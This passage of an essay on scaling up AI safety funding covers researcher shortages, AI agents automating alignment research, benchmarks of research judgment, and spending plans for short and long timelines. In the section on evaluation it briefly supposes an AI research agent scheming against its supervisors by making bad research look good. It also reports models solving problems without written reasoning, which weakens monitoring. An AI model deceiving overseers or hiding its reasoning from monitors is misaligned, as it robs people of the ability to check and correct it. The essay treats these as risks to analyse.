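Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its own work and that the field has more promising projects than people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also describe a shortage of people to pursue promising directions in alignment.

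Suppose a field's budget triples in one year and then stays level, while its trained workforce can grow by only 40% a year. Spending per researcher more than doubles in the first year, and the workforce takes over three years to triple. Some of the money can usefully go to computing power, but some will go to higher pay. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to consider raising salaries, and Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms. Higher pay helps the field if it attracts people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, but much less if safety groups hire from one another.

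Scientists are reluctant to change topics, which limited the NIH's targeted grants, so a surge in safety funding will probably recruit most easily from nearby work. An engineer who already tests AI models should find evaluations familiar, while a pure mathematician has more to learn. Coefficient Giving has committed $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute to attract top mathematicians.

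The shortage also affects how funders choose projects. Coefficient Giving now typically needs only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. The wartime research office also moved quickly, but leaner review leaves fewer people to notice a weak proposal.

Funders are trying both ways the wartime office organized research. The Alignment Project spreads money over many small grants, as the office did for malaria drugs. This arrangement suits separate tests and small experiments. Resolution plans to bring 40 to 80 staff together, as the office did for radar, which suits work whose parts must fit together.

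### If AI systems do much of the research

Much of the historical evidence about people would matter less if AI could do their work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between training with a weaker supervisor and training on correct answers.

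*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on separate tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. More time might have helped the human researchers, but few funders could hire 28 experts for every such problem.

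AI is also getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models and experts designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

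The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems whose results were quick and easy to check. Their study and Anthropic's experiments are therefore most informative about the parts of safety research that already have a good measure of progress.

AI has done worse at judging proposals for safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score such proposals and then discuss their disagreements. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs with clear differences, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of those pairs.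 The 60% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and researchers can agree on a proposal and still be wrong.

Judging the research may therefore become the bottleneck. Suppose a project takes nine weeks of research and one week of checking by an expert. If AI does the research almost instantly, the expert can complete ten projects in ten weeks instead of one. Paying for more AI agents can't raise output beyond that, so extra money helps only if it pays for more experts or better ways of checking.

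The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also treats evaluation as a central problem, and adds that the AI doing the research might be scheming against its supervisors. A scheming model might try to make bad research look good, a risk that a vaccine candidate does not pose. Even an honest model's errors could go unnoticed on questions that only fallible human judgment can settle.

Automation would lower adjustment costs, because a funder can rent computing power faster than it can train scientists. It also gives funders a reason to delay some spending. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, a result that takes 16 hours of computing today would take one hour in a year. Final scores, which improve more slowly, would rise only about 1.8-fold over that year. If there is time, a funder can postpone easily checked work until it is cheaper, but it should start training expert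 judges and developing better tests now, because both take years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Moon stayed equally hard to reach while NASA built its rockets, but AI safety researchers face more capable models every few months. Many monitoring methods rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A field can therefore become less ready over time. This also happened to malaria programs when mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide on bed nets.

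Companies also hold the most capable models and much of the computing power, so outside researchers depend on them for access. Even Resolution, with $160 million, plans no large training runs. Celera's restrictions on gene data held back later research, so the terms of access to AI models could matter as much as the size of grants.

The same companies are the main buyers of safety methods. They have good reason to adopt a cheap method that makes their products more reliable, but less reason to adopt one that makes a model slower or weaker. Hammond complained that companies were not racing to train models that gave up some performance to be easier to understand. Efficient refrigerators had a similar problem, and government standards helped create a market for them.

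Competition among AI developers sets the deadline for safety research, whereas President Kennedy chose his own deadline for the Moon landing. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, but it shows how automated research could shorten the time available for safety work as well as help researchers use that time.

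Safety research can speed up AI development, leaving less time to make AI safe, whereas vaccine funding in 2020 carried no comparable risk of speeding up the virus. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that a test of judgment about safety research could help Anthropic improve its models' research judgment in general. One reply said it was unclear how far such gains would carry over to other research.

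Future funding may depend on the AI industry too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only part of that would go to AI safety. A fall in AI share prices could then cut the budgets of groups that scrutinize AI companies. The withdrawal of a few donors has already damaged malaria programs.

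### A rapid surge, steady growth or slower AI

Supporters of a rapid surge think powerful AI may be only a few years away. Resolution argues that AI developers are moving fast with more resources and quicker feedback than alignment researchers, who need the same advantages. Coefficient Giving adds that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more today than in two years. It believes most of its work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took longer to arrive.

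The NIH doubling is the main historical argument for steadier growth. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a different argument, that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The search for cancer viruses supports this, since its planners weren't looking for what became its most valuable results. But such breakthroughs can take decades, and patient funding won't help AI safety if they come too late.

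Others would rather extend the deadline. A commenter on *Manhattan project for aligned AI* suggested using clear evidence of danger to get strict security policies adopted, so that an alignment project could take 30 years instead of five. If alignment requires four years of steps that must be done in order, a project can't meet a three-year deadline however much funding it has, but with enough funding it might meet a five-year one.

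Hammond thought AGI would come unless governments carried out an "implausible, world-wide crackdown" on AI research. Even a modest delay could help, but only if researchers have the money and access they need to use it.

### Short and long timelines

The following advice is an inference from the ten surges, none of which resembles AI safety closely.

If AI systems much more capable than people are likely within about three years, funders should spend quickly on evaluations, monitoring, security and research into failures that can already be measured, and accept some waste to save time. They should also reserve computing power and negotiate access to models before they know which projects will need them, much as governments paid for vaccine factories before the trials ended. Making sure such systems have the intended aims is a harder problem, and more money may not produce the missing science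 in time. Slowing AI development could therefore help more than doubling the budget again.

If such systems are more than a decade away, funding should grow at about the rate at which the field can train good researchers. More of it should go to students, basic research on how training generalizes, and measures of progress that predict behavior outside the test. A funder that receives a windfall should save part of it, which would also protect researchers if AI share prices fall.

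Nobody knows which timeline is right, so funders need plans they can adjust. Resolution's grant is a useful model because $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.
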